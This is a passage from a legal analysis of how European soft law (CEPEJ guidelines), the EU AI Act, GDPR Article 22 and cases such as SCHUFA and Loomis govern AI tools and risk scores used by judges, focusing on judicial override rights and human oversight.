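CEPEJ also adds protections that the Charter lacked. No one may make the use of AI outputs mandatory, and judges should be able to opt out of receiving suggestions altogether. Judges must still give the usual reasons for their judgment, but no one may require them to justify specifically why they departed from a recommendation. This rule addresses a concern that CEPEJ's experts raised in 2018, when they warned that departing from a prediction would become a burden.

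The ban stops courts from requiring written reasons for overrides, which would help them find out whether judges were correcting the software's mistakes or adding their own. CEPEJ is probably right to accept this loss, at least where a government might punish judges for departing from the software's output. A court could still ask judges to give reasons voluntarily.

Some of the other guidelines are in tension with judges' freedom to depart from AI recommendations. CEPEJ wants full traceability, and the technical standard it cites for this calls for detailed logs that include user interactions. A government could use such logs to monitor which judges depart from the recommendations and how often. CEPEJ says the data should remain under the judiciary's exclusive control, but a court that runs its software on a ministry's servers may not be able to guarantee this.

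CEPEJ also says that judges should not have to activate an AI system, because procedural law should determine its use in advance. This is hard to reconcile with the right to opt out. The most natural reading is that the law turns the system on by default and the judge may turn it off. But people tend to keep defaults, so judges would have more effective control if they had to request the AI's suggestion instead.

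CEPEJ's position on persuasion contains a similar tension. It does not want developers to maximise their models' persuasiveness, since this could put undue psychological pressure on judges. But for decisions about liberty, it recommends systems that promote alternatives to imprisonment. The judge should at least know that someone else has chosen this preference, even though many people would welcome it and wrongful detention is a grave error.

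The guidelines on transparency say that courts should document any use of generative AI in decision-making, and that the parties have a right to know which elements of a ruling it assisted with. CEPEJ also says that courts should use only interpretable models that reveal their internal decision-making. Taken literally, this would probably rule out every current large language model, although the guidelines are largely about such models. Requiring systems to indicate the source of each statement is more workable, because a judge can check a source.

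Finally, the state should take responsibility for harm from judicial errors or failures of generative AI and may not use the technology's complexity or autonomy as an excuse. This is compatible with the judge's exclusive responsibility for the decision. If a judge relies on an invented precedent, an appeal court can correct the judgment, while the state may owe the losing party compensation for damage suffered in the meantime. State liability could also make judges more independent, because a judge who fears personal liability has a motive to follow the software and blame it later. But CEPEJ refers only to existing principles of governmental liability, so what a litigant can recover depends on national law.

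### The binding law behind the guidelines

Oberto (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Judicial Activities*, describes the Charter as soft law, meaning rules without binding legal force. He presides over a CEPEJ working group, so he has no reason to play down its work. The other texts are not binding either. The Assessment Tool is a form that officials may choose to fill in, and CEPEJ introduces its 2025 guidelines as practical advice. Where CEPEJ writes that outputs "shall" never bind, the word shows how strongly CEPEJ supports the rule but does not create a legal duty. The CCJE's opinion is also advisory. According to its *Abridged Meeting Report* (2023), the CCJE invited the Committee of Ministers, in which the member states' governments are represented, "to take note" of the opinion.

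The Council of Europe also has a treaty on AI, usually called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (CETS 225). It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. States that join must take measures to stop AI from undermining judicial independence and access to justice, but they can largely choose which measures, and the treaty contains no rule against AI outputs binding a judge. More than fifty countries have endorsed it, counting the members of the EU, but neither endorsing nor signing it makes it binding. The treaty takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and then only for the states that have ratified it. In its guidelines, CEPEJ tells courts to respect the Framework Convention and does not limit this advice to states that have ratified it.

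Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights already binds all 46 member states. It applies to criminal charges and to disputes over civil rights and obligations, which cover most of what ordinary courts do. A litigant who has used up domestic remedies can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, whose judgment the state must follow. Most of CEPEJ's rules on control are attempts to spell out what Article 6 requires when a court uses AI. A tribunal would hardly be independent if a ministry ordered its judges to follow a risk score. A hearing might be unfair if the judge relied on a score that the defence could not examine. CEPEJ's experts argued in 2018 that the defence must be able to challenge an algorithm's scientific validity and the weight it gives to each factor.

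Article 6 may not support all of CEPEJ's rules. CEPEJ itself notes that the right of access to a court is not absolute. In 2015 the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly accepted online dispute resolution on condition that the parties could still appeal to a court that meets the standards of Article 6. By the same logic, an automated first decision might be acceptable if a judge could later hear the whole case afresh. CEPEJ's ban on total automation may therefore be stricter than the Convention requires. Article 6 alone also seems unlikely to give judges a right not to explain why they override an AI output, unless somebody used the explanations to pressure them.

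The CCJE discusses Strasbourg cases on courtroom technology, but they concern video links, not AI. The Court once treated a defendant's physical absence from the hearing as a breach of Article 6. In cases such as *Marcello Viola v. Italy* (2006), it later accepted participation by video under certain conditions. The CCJE adds that a secure video link may give a defendant enough privacy to consult a lawyer, which earlier technology could not. These cases suggest that the Court would assess how a particular AI system affects the hearing rather than reject AI as such. The comparison is imperfect because an AI error can be harder to notice than a failed video link. For example, a litigant may never find out that an AI summary left out her best argument.

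### Can anyone enforce soft law?

An obvious criticism of CEPEJ's approach is that a court can ignore it without consequence. Under the Charter, public bodies and companies should regularly review how far they follow the principles, explain any gaps and draw up a plan to close them. Independent authorities "could" assess them from time to time. CEPEJ provides no penalty for failing to carry out these reviews, and a litigant cannot win a case just by showing that a court ignored the Charter.

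In 2018 CEPEJ's experts defended choosing ethics over legislation by arguing that merely adopting laws on AI "seems vain", because digital technology crosses borders. This argument is weak when applied to courts, because even if a model comes from abroad, each state decides which software its own judges use and can regulate that by statute. The CCJE's call for legislation five years later is more convincing, and the EU has since passed the AI Act.

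Soft law can still have legal effects when a binding instrument incorporates it. A parliament can copy CEPEJ's wording into a statute. A court administration can require software companies to complete the Assessment Tool as part of their bids, and CEPEJ suggests using the answers to hold the companies to account. CEPEJ also recommends formal contracts that set out who is liable for failures and bar companies from training their models on court data without permission. The state can enforce such a contract, but a litigant usually cannot.

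The Strasbourg Court can also give soft law some weight. In *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008), a trade union rights case, it confirmed that it uses non-binding Council of Europe texts to interpret the Convention. It referred mainly to texts by the Committee of Ministers and the Parliamentary Assembly, so it might give less weight to guidelines from an expert body. Even so, a judge whose superiors demand reasons for every override can point to a text that officials from across Europe have approved, and a government that disagreed with the text would have to explain why.

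These routes work best against open pressure, such as instructing judges by circular to follow the score. They are much less useful when a judge follows the software out of habit, because nobody has given an order and the judgment looks like any other. Binding law would face the same difficulty. A litigant can complain about the influence of AI only if she knows the court used it, so in practice enforcement depends on whether the court recorded the use and told her.

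## What does the EU's AI Act require of AI used by courts?

Unlike the Council of Europe experts' guidelines, the AI Act is binding law throughout the European Union, but it contains no explicit rule that an AI output may not bind a judge. The Act treats AI mainly as a product that must be safe to sell and use. Most of its duties fall on the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Others fall on the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. A court that buys drafting software is normally the deployer, while one that builds its own may be both provider and deployer.

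The Act's requirements for an AI system depend mostly on whether it is high-risk, meaning that the Act permits it subject to strict requirements because of its intended purpose. The most detailed guide for courts on which systems are high-risk is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission, the EU's executive, released the draft for comment on 19 May 2026. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission later extended the consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year, so the wording of the examples may change. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority, but the national authorities that supervise the market will probably use the guidelines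 as their starting point.

### How court software becomes high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk. Point 8(a) covers AI intended to be used by a judicial authority, or on its behalf, to help the authority research and interpret facts and the law and apply the law to a concrete set of facts. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, if the outcome has legal effects for the parties.

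The user matters as much as the task. In the European Commission's view, an expert whom the court appoints may be acting on its behalf, but an expert hired by one of the parties is not. The parties' lawyers are also outside point 8(a). If an airline's lawyer uses a program to find the precedents that best fit a cancelled flight, the program is not high-risk under this point, whereas a program built to do the same for the judge is. (Prosecutors generally come under the Act's separate rules for law enforcement.)

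Point 8(a) joins its two tasks with "and", so on a literal reading a system would have to help with both research and applying the law to be covered. The Commission reads the tasks as alternatives, because help with either can greatly affect an individual decision. This makes the category much wider, since a research tool may never apply the law. The Commission's reading fits the Act's purpose better than it fits the wording, and a company that wants to keep its research tool outside the rules could ask the Court of Justice to reject it.

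A system's intended purpose is the use its provider describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. That purpose is easy to identify for a tool sold only to courts. But most of the states that reported to CEPEJ that their courts use generative AI named general-purpose products, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot. Under the draft, a product counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. The European Commission adds that excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes that use.

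If the provider does clearly exclude such uses and a court sets up the product to draft judgments anyway, the court has changed the intended purpose and may take on the provider's duties itself. It might get little help from the original provider. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Under the amended rules, the original provider does not have to hand over its documentation if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

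The European Commission says that a judge having the last word has "no effect on the classification" of a system as high-risk, because the judge's involvement does not change what the system is for. The Act requires human oversight of systems because they are high-risk, so it would be circular if that oversight stopped them from being high-risk. Labelling a draft judgment "advisory" or "non-binding" therefore does not exempt the software from the rules. A system can be high-risk even if it only provides information and recommends no result, as long as its help is relevant to the decision.

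### The Article 6(3) exemption

The Article 6(3) exemption releases a system from high-risk status if it falls under Annex III but does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The provider has to show that the system is intended for at least one of four kinds of task:

- (a) A narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories or finding duplicates. Software that ranks documents or labels them "useful" and "less useful" does not qualify, because it makes a value judgement that can shape the decision.
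- (b) Improving the result of a human activity that is already complete. The software may refine the work but must not be meant to produce a materially different result.
- (c) Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them. The software may point out that a finished decision differs from earlier ones, but a person has to review the matter properly before anything changes.
- (d) Preparing for an assessment, for instance by indexing or linking files. A recommendation on the particular case is more than preparation.

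The European Commission wants authorities to read these conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. But a system that meets one of them need not pass a further test of how much harm it could do.

The provider also decides whether its system qualifies for the exemption. It must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database before putting it on the market or into service. A national market surveillance authority can ask for the reasons, reclassify the system and fine a provider that used the exemption to get around the rules. The Digital Omnibus kept the registration requirement but shortened what providers have to enter. Self-assessment saves much paperwork for harmless tools, but it has the same weakness as CEPEJ's questionnaire, in which officials grade their own systems. Article 6 gives a litigant who doubts the exemption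 no right to see the provider's reasons.

A system that profiles people can never be exempt. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or likely behaviour. Scoring the risk that a defendant will reoffend is profiling, so a provider cannot claim an exemption on the ground that the score only helps prepare the judge's own assessment. Simply grouping people by age or sex is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve predicting or judging anything about them.

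The bar on exempting systems that profile people may also protect judges. The Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions and also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. It might have qualified under condition (c), but it loses the exemption because it profiles the recruiters. By the same logic, software that compares a court's rulings with its past practice could be exempt, but it would lose the exemption if it also rated individual judges. The Act would still permit it as a high-risk system, so the danger remains that a ministry will watch which judges depart from the norm.

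### Where the Commission draws the line

The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a web page that lists the court examples from the draft, classifies software that drafts judgments as high-risk. This includes software that drafts small-claims decisions or orders to pay undisputed debts, even if it works from structured data and legal templates. Such software is too close to the decision to qualify for any exemption. The pilot in Erding, which aims to draft judgments against airlines that have filed no defence, would therefore probably be high-risk. CEPEJ's recommendation of small claims as a good place to start with AI is compatible with this classification, because high-risk software is allowed.

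The Commission classifies the parts of an AI system together. One of its examples is software for repetitive cases that sorts similar claims by their facts, looks up earlier decisions, and prepares passages of text for the new judgment. The sorting alone could be exempt as a preparatory task, but the whole system is high-risk because its combined outputs may influence the result. A tool like OLGA, which groups diesel claims for a German court, might therefore be exempt until somebody connects it to a module that suggests text for the judgment. This rule prevents a provider from splitting a drafting tool into several harmless-looking pieces. The Commission also applies it to AI agents that work together.

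Matching precedents to the facts of a case is also high-risk, but searching for precedents usually is not. A system that reads the file on a cancelled flight, picks the relevant judgments and suggests how they apply is doing part of the judge's core work. A public database that lets people search case law in ordinary language and summarises the decisions it finds is exempt as a narrow procedural tool. This distinction will be hard to apply to language models, because a judge can type "storm, cancelled flight" into a search box or paste in the whole claim. A judge who pastes in the claim gets the kind of help that the Commission considers high-risk, even though the provider's stated purpose may be the same in both cases.

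The draft is also unclear about summaries. The European Commission treats summaries of published decisions as compatible with the exemption, but in another passage it says that identifying the relevant legal aspects and summarising a text is likely to be high-risk. The best way to reconcile the two passages is probably to distinguish a summary of a published judgment, which helps everyone who reads it, from a summary of the file in a pending case, which affects what the judge deciding that case sees.

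Plain transcription is outside point 8(a), so it needs no exemption. The Commission accepts that a faulty transcript may end up in the evidence and affect someone's fundamental rights, but it still considers the purpose purely technical unless the software also selects the key arguments or evaluates what people said. Anonymisation and allocating cases by workload and specialisation are outside for a similar reason. Classification therefore depends on what the software is for, not on how much damage a mistake could do. A missing word in a transcript can decide a case, but transcription software is still not high-risk. Software that drafts an order for an undisputed €250 is high-risk, although the order is unlikely to hurt anyone.

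The Commission's treatment of chronologies is less convincing. It exempts software that reconstructs a timeline from the evidence from the rules because, it says, the software organises the material without evaluating it. But a timeline of a cancelled flight has to include some events and leave out others. If it omits the airport's closure, the judge may have no reason to look for it.

A check that runs after the judge has drafted the decision falls under the exemption for improving finished work. The software compares the draft with the file and lists factual points that the judge seems not to have addressed, such as the airline's weather report. It must not assess credibility, work out what happened or suggest an answer. The exemption gives courts a legal incentive to let the judge write first, which also avoids the anchoring effect of a ready-made draft. But it is hard to reconcile with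 another passage in the guidelines, under which an improvement should not change anyone's legal position, because a reminder about the weather report is most valuable when it leads the judge to change the result. The exemption makes sense only if the new result counts as the judge's work, which seems fair as long as the software only points out the omission.

### What the judge must be able to do

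Article 14 requires high-risk systems to have human oversight, the Act's term for measures that let people understand, monitor, disregard, reverse or stop a system. The provider must build these measures into the system or identify measures that the deployer can take. The article's fourth paragraph lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate" (European Commission, *Article 14*, current text).

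Under Article 14(4), the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, and to monitor it for faults (point a). For example, a judge who uses a drafting tool in an airline dispute should know that it uses the passenger's claim but not the airline's reply. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias (point b) and interpret the output correctly (point c), so that nobody mistakes a risk score for a percentage.

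Point (d) comes closest to a rule that outputs are not binding. The person must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar (point e). A single judge will seldom need to do this, but a court would if its software began inserting invented precedents into hundreds of drafts.

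Point (d) is stronger than CEPEJ's 2018 Charter because it does not require the case to be unusual, but weaker than CEPEJ's 2025 guidelines because it does not stop anyone from making judges justify each override. It also regulates how the provider supplies the product, and a ministry that orders its judges to follow the software leaves the product, including its override function, unchanged. Article 26, which sets out the duties of deployers, offers a better argument against such an order.

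*Automation bias in the AI Act* examines how the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers. It argues that the focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty to enable awareness will be hard to enforce. This is a serious objection for courts, where the context includes the judge's caseload. Awareness also does little against the default effect. However, Article 14 requires the whole system, including its interface, to allow effective oversight, so a provider cannot comply just by adding a warning label. An authority could object to a screen that hides the evidence behind a large "accept" button, but someone would first have to show that the design causes judges to miss errors.

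### What the court owes the judge and the litigant

Under Article 26, a court that deploys a high-risk system must use it according to the instructions. *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, shows that the court must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Judges whose ministry forbids them to depart from a system's score lack the necessary authority. "Support" is vague but could well include time, in which case a court that gives a judge sixty drafts to review in a morning would be in breach.

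Article 26 does not require the overseer to be the judge who hears the case. A court could presumably have a technician watch for faults across all cases. But anyone other than the judge who decided whether to follow the output in a particular judgment would be interfering in the judge's decision. If the ministry runs the software, it is the deployer and therefore assigns the overseers, which raises a concern about judicial independence.

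The deployer must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. The wording, which the compliance company Bluenote Logic reproduces, refers to natural persons, so in the flight case the court would have to inform the passenger but not the airline, although the airline has the same interest in a fair hearing. The duty partly solves the problem that litigants cannot challenge the use of AI if they don't know about it. It does not cover systems that are exempt or outside point 8(a), so it would not require the court to tell a passenger that software built the timeline in her case.

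Article 27 requires public bodies, and some private ones, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. A court would have to describe how and how often it will use the system, whom this may affect, what harm could follow, how human oversight will work, and what it will do if things go wrong. To do this, it would have to consider workloads as well as the software. The Digital Omnibus made the assessment easier. Deployers may reuse parts of their data protection assessment, and the EU's AI Office is to prepare a questionnaire, automated if possible. As with CEPEJ's form, the danger is that courts will fill in the questionnaire as a formality.

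Article 86 gives some people a right to an explanation after a decision is made. Its text, reproduced in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of most of the high-risk systems in Annex III. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must believe it has an adverse impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

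Courts already give reasons for their judgments, so Article 86 adds a right to an explanation of the AI's part. The research programme AlgoSoc published an opinion piece arguing that this right may have limited practical effect, because it applies only to high-risk systems and EU data protection law already contains a similar right. The overlap is less of a problem for courts, because the data protection right mainly concerns decisions without meaningful human involvement, whereas Article 86 can also cover a judge who relied on a recommendation. A greater difficulty is that a court may deny that its decision was "on the basis of" the output. It could say that the judge read the file, agreed with the draft and was free to ignore it. Calling an output advisory does not affect the system's classification, but a court could still raise that argument when a litigant asks for an explanation.

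### The legal weight of recital 61

The Act says that people should decide cases, but it does so in a recital, one of the numbered paragraphs that come before the articles and explain the legislators' reasons. Recital 61 says that AI may support judges' decision-making power or independence but should not replace it, and that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity".

Recitals do not bind on their own, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. In *Nilsson* (1998), the Court of Justice held that the preamble to an EU act, which contains the recitals, has no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from the act's provisions. Recital 61 can therefore help settle what an unclear article means, but a litigant cannot win a case just by showing that a court ignored the recital.

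Point 8(a) covers systems that "assist" a judicial authority. If a member state passed a law under which software decides undefended flight claims and sends out the judgments, the state might argue that point 8(a) does not apply because the software replaces the authority. The Court of Justice would probably read "assist" broadly enough to cover the software, because the recital shows that the legislators wanted to prevent such replacement and it would be absurd if a system escaped the rules by doing it. The European Commission seems to assume the same when it writes of systems that generate "(draft) decisions" in small claims, since the brackets suggest that finished decisions count too.

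However, high-risk status would not make the automatic judgments unlawful. The state would have to arrange for people to monitor the system and reverse its outputs, and it could argue that having a judge step in after an objection is enough. Article 14 does not clearly require a human to approve each judgment before it takes effect. A passenger or airline that wanted to stop the practice would do better to rely on the right to a fair trial in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which is binding, and cite the recital in support. The Commission ties the recital to that right and to the EU treaty's rule on effective judicial protection.

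When EU legislators have wanted a right to human review, they have put it in binding provisions. In 2025 they amended the directive on out-of-court consumer disputes so that parties must be told if the dispute body uses automated means in its decision-making, and may ask for a human to review the outcome. This applies even to software too simple to count as AI. A passenger who takes a €250 claim to such a body will have a more explicit right to human review than the AI Act gives her in court. The legislators may have thought that a court needs no such rule because it has a judge by definition, but an automatic judgment would remove that assurance.

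### When the rules apply

The duties for high-risk AI systems used by courts were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus moved the date for systems under Annex III to 2 December 2027. The European Union said it postponed the duties because technical standards and national supervisory authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance much more expensive.

Many courts will have longer than that. If a system is on the market or in service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The date that counts is when the first unit of the same type and model was released. A company could sell its drafting software to one court in November 2027 and to fifty more in 2029, and none of those copies would have to comply before August 2030 as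 long as the design stayed the same. This gives providers a reason to release court software early and then avoid improving it. But providers of software built on language models tend to replace the underlying model often, and doing so may well count as a significant change.

The delay satisfied few critics of the Act. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the demands on high-risk systems are excessive and that the EU has only given itself more time. The complaint has some force for tools that do routine court work, since one that drafts orders for undisputed debts faces the same category of rules as one that drafts contested judgments. However, Article 14 scales oversight to the risk and context, so a court need not watch both tools equally closely. From a litigant's perspective, the objection is instead that courts can keep introducing these tools for years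 before the main safeguards apply.

It is less clear when Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, starts to apply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the date as 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed only parts of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so a litigant could argue that she already has the right. The court could answer that no system is legally high-risk yet, because the classification rules are among those postponed, and that the transitional provision for existing systems covers the whole Regulation, not just one chapter. The court probably has the stronger case, although it leads to the odd result that the right is formally in force but applies to almost nothing.

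Some parts of the Act already bind courts. The bans on certain AI practices have mostly applied since February 2025, and Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* notes that formal enforcement of the bans, the transparency rules and the AI literacy duty began on 2 August 2026. The literacy duty is the most relevant to judges' control, but the Omnibus weakened it. Courts must take measures to support their staff in learning about AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A judge may therefore receive a drafting tool in 2026 with some training but no enforceable right under the Act to the information, time or override function that Articles 14 and 26 will later require. Until then, national procedural law and the right to a fair trial mainly protect the judge. Litigants can also use Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which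 restricts solely automated decisions.

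## When does advice legally count as the decision?

A judge who formally makes the decision and is free to reject a risk score may still follow it nearly every time. Courts and lawmakers have drawn the line between advice and decision in different places. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the company involved, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a score can itself be a decision if whoever receives it draws strongly on it. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges consider a score as long as it is not the determinative factor. French law forbids judges to base certain decisions on a score, whatever weight they would give it.

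### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision. The CJEU divides this into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing (which includes profiling), and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. A judgment is clearly a decision with legal effects, so whether Article 22 applies to judges depends almost entirely on the word "solely".

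In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture and comes from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. They therefore rejected a literal reading of the article, under which it would stop applying as soon as a human clicked "accept". The guidelines are not binding, but they bring the article close to the idea of effective control. A judge always has the authority to change the decision but may not have considered all the data.

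Article 22 permits solely automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. Courts do not make contracts with litigants, and a defendant who agrees to a score because they are afraid of annoying the judge has not really consented freely. In practice, a court would therefore need a law authorising the decision. That law must give the person at least the right to have a human intervene, to express their view and to contest the decision. The CJEU treats Article 22 as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody has invoked it.

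### A score that counts as a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells information on whether people are likely to pay their debts. It assigns a person to a group with similar characteristics and predicts their behaviour from how the group behaved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in the judgment as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the company what data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

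That last argument is the commercial equivalent of calling an output non-binding. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. OQ then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

The CJEU rejected SCHUFA's argument. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling. For the remaining condition, a significant effect on OQ, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. The CJEU held that producing a score is itself a decision under Article 22 when the score plays such a "determining role". This places the decision with the company that calculates the score rather than with the bank. Producing the score still counts as a decision if a bank employee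 reads the file carefully, as long as the bank draws strongly on the score.

The CJEU wanted to close a gap in protection. If the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind it to OQ. The bank might have to, but it generally could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the result depends on a factual finding. The CJEU did not examine any bank's files. Its judgment gives no percentage, so it is unclear how a court should rule if it finds that a low score leads to refusal in 70% of cases. "Strongly" suggests that the score need not be the only influence, but "almost all" suggests that a moderate influence is not enough.

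A score that counts as a decision can still be legal if a national law authorises it. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law did so, because the relevant provision regulated how others may use a score but not how a company produces it. A country that wanted its courts to rely heavily on an outside company's scores would need a law that regulates how the company produces them as well as how the courts use them.

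### What the person can find out

In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (February 2025), the CJEU considered what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The CJEU states in its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

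The company does not have to hand over its algorithm, but it must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to produce the person's profile, according to *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a summary by the Swiss banking law centre CDBF. If the company claims business secrecy, it still has to give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. This is a sensible compromise. A defendant with a high risk score gains little from a page of formulas, but she can contest the score if she learns that two old arrests raised it from 4 to 8, especially if one of them was a case of mistaken identity.

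### The plan to amend Article 22

The EU is revising the GDPR through a separate Digital Omnibus from the one that amended the AI Act in July 2026. The European Commission proposed it in November 2025, with an explanatory recital under which solely automated decisions "are allowed when specific conditions are met". EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

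Many governments seem to have had similar doubts. In April 2026 the presidency of the Council of the EU, where the member states negotiate legislation, proposed a compromise in *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) that keeps the prohibition and retains only a clarification about contracts. Under the May version, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a company could automate a decision that a contract makes necessary even if a human could take it. None of this is law yet. Lexie White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the governments agreed on their position in October 2026 and that talks with the European Parliament can begin once it has agreed on its own.

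The clarification would make little difference to judges, since courts do not contract with the people before them. The choice between a prohibition with exceptions and a conditional permission could matter more. Both wordings allow much the same decisions as written, but it is easier to argue for a narrow reading of an exception than of a permission.

### Can the SCHUFA reasoning apply to a judge?

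The GDPR applies to courts, but not to all their work. The Council of the EU notes that a separate directive, the Law Enforcement Directive, covers the authorities that prosecute crimes and carry out criminal penalties. It also applies to criminal courts, and Article 11 contains its own rule on automated decisions. A European defendant at a sentencing hearing can therefore cite SCHUFA only by analogy.

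The GDPR applies directly in civil and family cases, and in 2023 the CJEU applied it to a civil court's order to produce documents as evidence. However, the GDPR bars the ordinary data protection authorities from supervising courts "acting in their judicial capacity". In 2022 the CJEU read that phrase broadly enough to cover a court's decision to let journalists see case documents. OQ could complain to a commissioner about SCHUFA, but a litigant who suspects a judge of copying a score has to raise it on appeal or with any supervisory body the judiciary has set up for itself. Member states may also restrict the rights in Article 22 by law to protect judicial independence and court proceedings.

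Even where the GDPR applies, the reasoning fits some courts better than others, because the CJEU stressed that three parties were involved. If an outside company scores a father in a custody dispute and the judge draws strongly on the score, the gap in legal protection is the same as in OQ's case, because the judge cannot explain the weights and the company will say that it only gave advice. If the court runs the software itself, there is no third party to hold responsible, and the father would have to argue that the judge's own involvement was only token.

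A government defending such a system would say that a judge, unlike a bank, has to hear both sides, give public reasons and expect an appeal. These differences probably defeat the analogy if the judge heard the parties on the score and addressed what they said. They are much less persuasive if the hearing was a formality, because it would be odd for a court's procedures to protect a score from review when the judge had not used them.

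Under SCHUFA, the score counts as a decision by the company, so the father has a right to an explanation and to human intervention from the company. This doesn't automatically cancel the judge's order.

### Loomis and the determinative factor

In Wisconsin, prosecutors believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk for pretrial, general and violent reoffending, the three scales used. It also included a warning that the scores were "not intended to determine the severity of the sentence" or whether to imprison someone. The prosecutor used them anyway to argue about the sentence. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision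 and "the risk assessment tools". Loomis received consecutive sentences totaling eleven years, six of them in confinement.

Loomis argued that using the scores violated due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He could not check their accuracy because the developer, Northpointe, treated the weights as a trade secret. He also said the scores described groups, not him, and took gender into account.

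The Supreme Court of Wisconsin responded to the secrecy objection that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions with his answers, such as how often police had arrested him, and he could correct them or use other evidence to argue that the scores were wrong. This response is weak because a defendant who confirms that the form correctly shows twelve arrests still does not know how much they count. If the rule in Dun & Bradstreet Austria had applied, Northpointe would have had to explain the principles behind Loomis's scores and let a court decide how much could stay secret.

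The court accepted the use of gender because a tool that ignored it would apparently misjudge both men and women, and it noted that Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim. It took the objection about groups more seriously. If a score were the determinative factor, the defendant might not have received an individual sentence, but as one factor among others, it gave the judge more complete information about him. The court expected judges to disregard scores that did not fit the defendant. It noted that Wisconsin's corrections department predicted its own staff would disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases.

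It therefore allowed the scores within limits. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison an offender or how severe the sentence should be. They also may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether the offender can safely be supervised in the community. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Permitted uses include setting the conditions of supervision and diverting low-risk offenders from prison. The second use is hard to reconcile with the first limit, since a judge who keeps someone out of prison because of a low score has used it to decide on imprisonment.

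Every sentencing report with COMPAS scores must now list these limits and give the judge five warnings:

- The developer has kept the weighting of the factors secret.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin's population. Its users must also keep checking and adjusting it as populations change.
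- Its developers made it for decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court intended the list of warnings to change as new research came in. The warnings are accurate and useful, but they are identical for every defendant, and a judge cannot use them to work out how far to discount a particular score of 8. The judge who sentenced Loomis had not received them, but the court still upheld the sentence.

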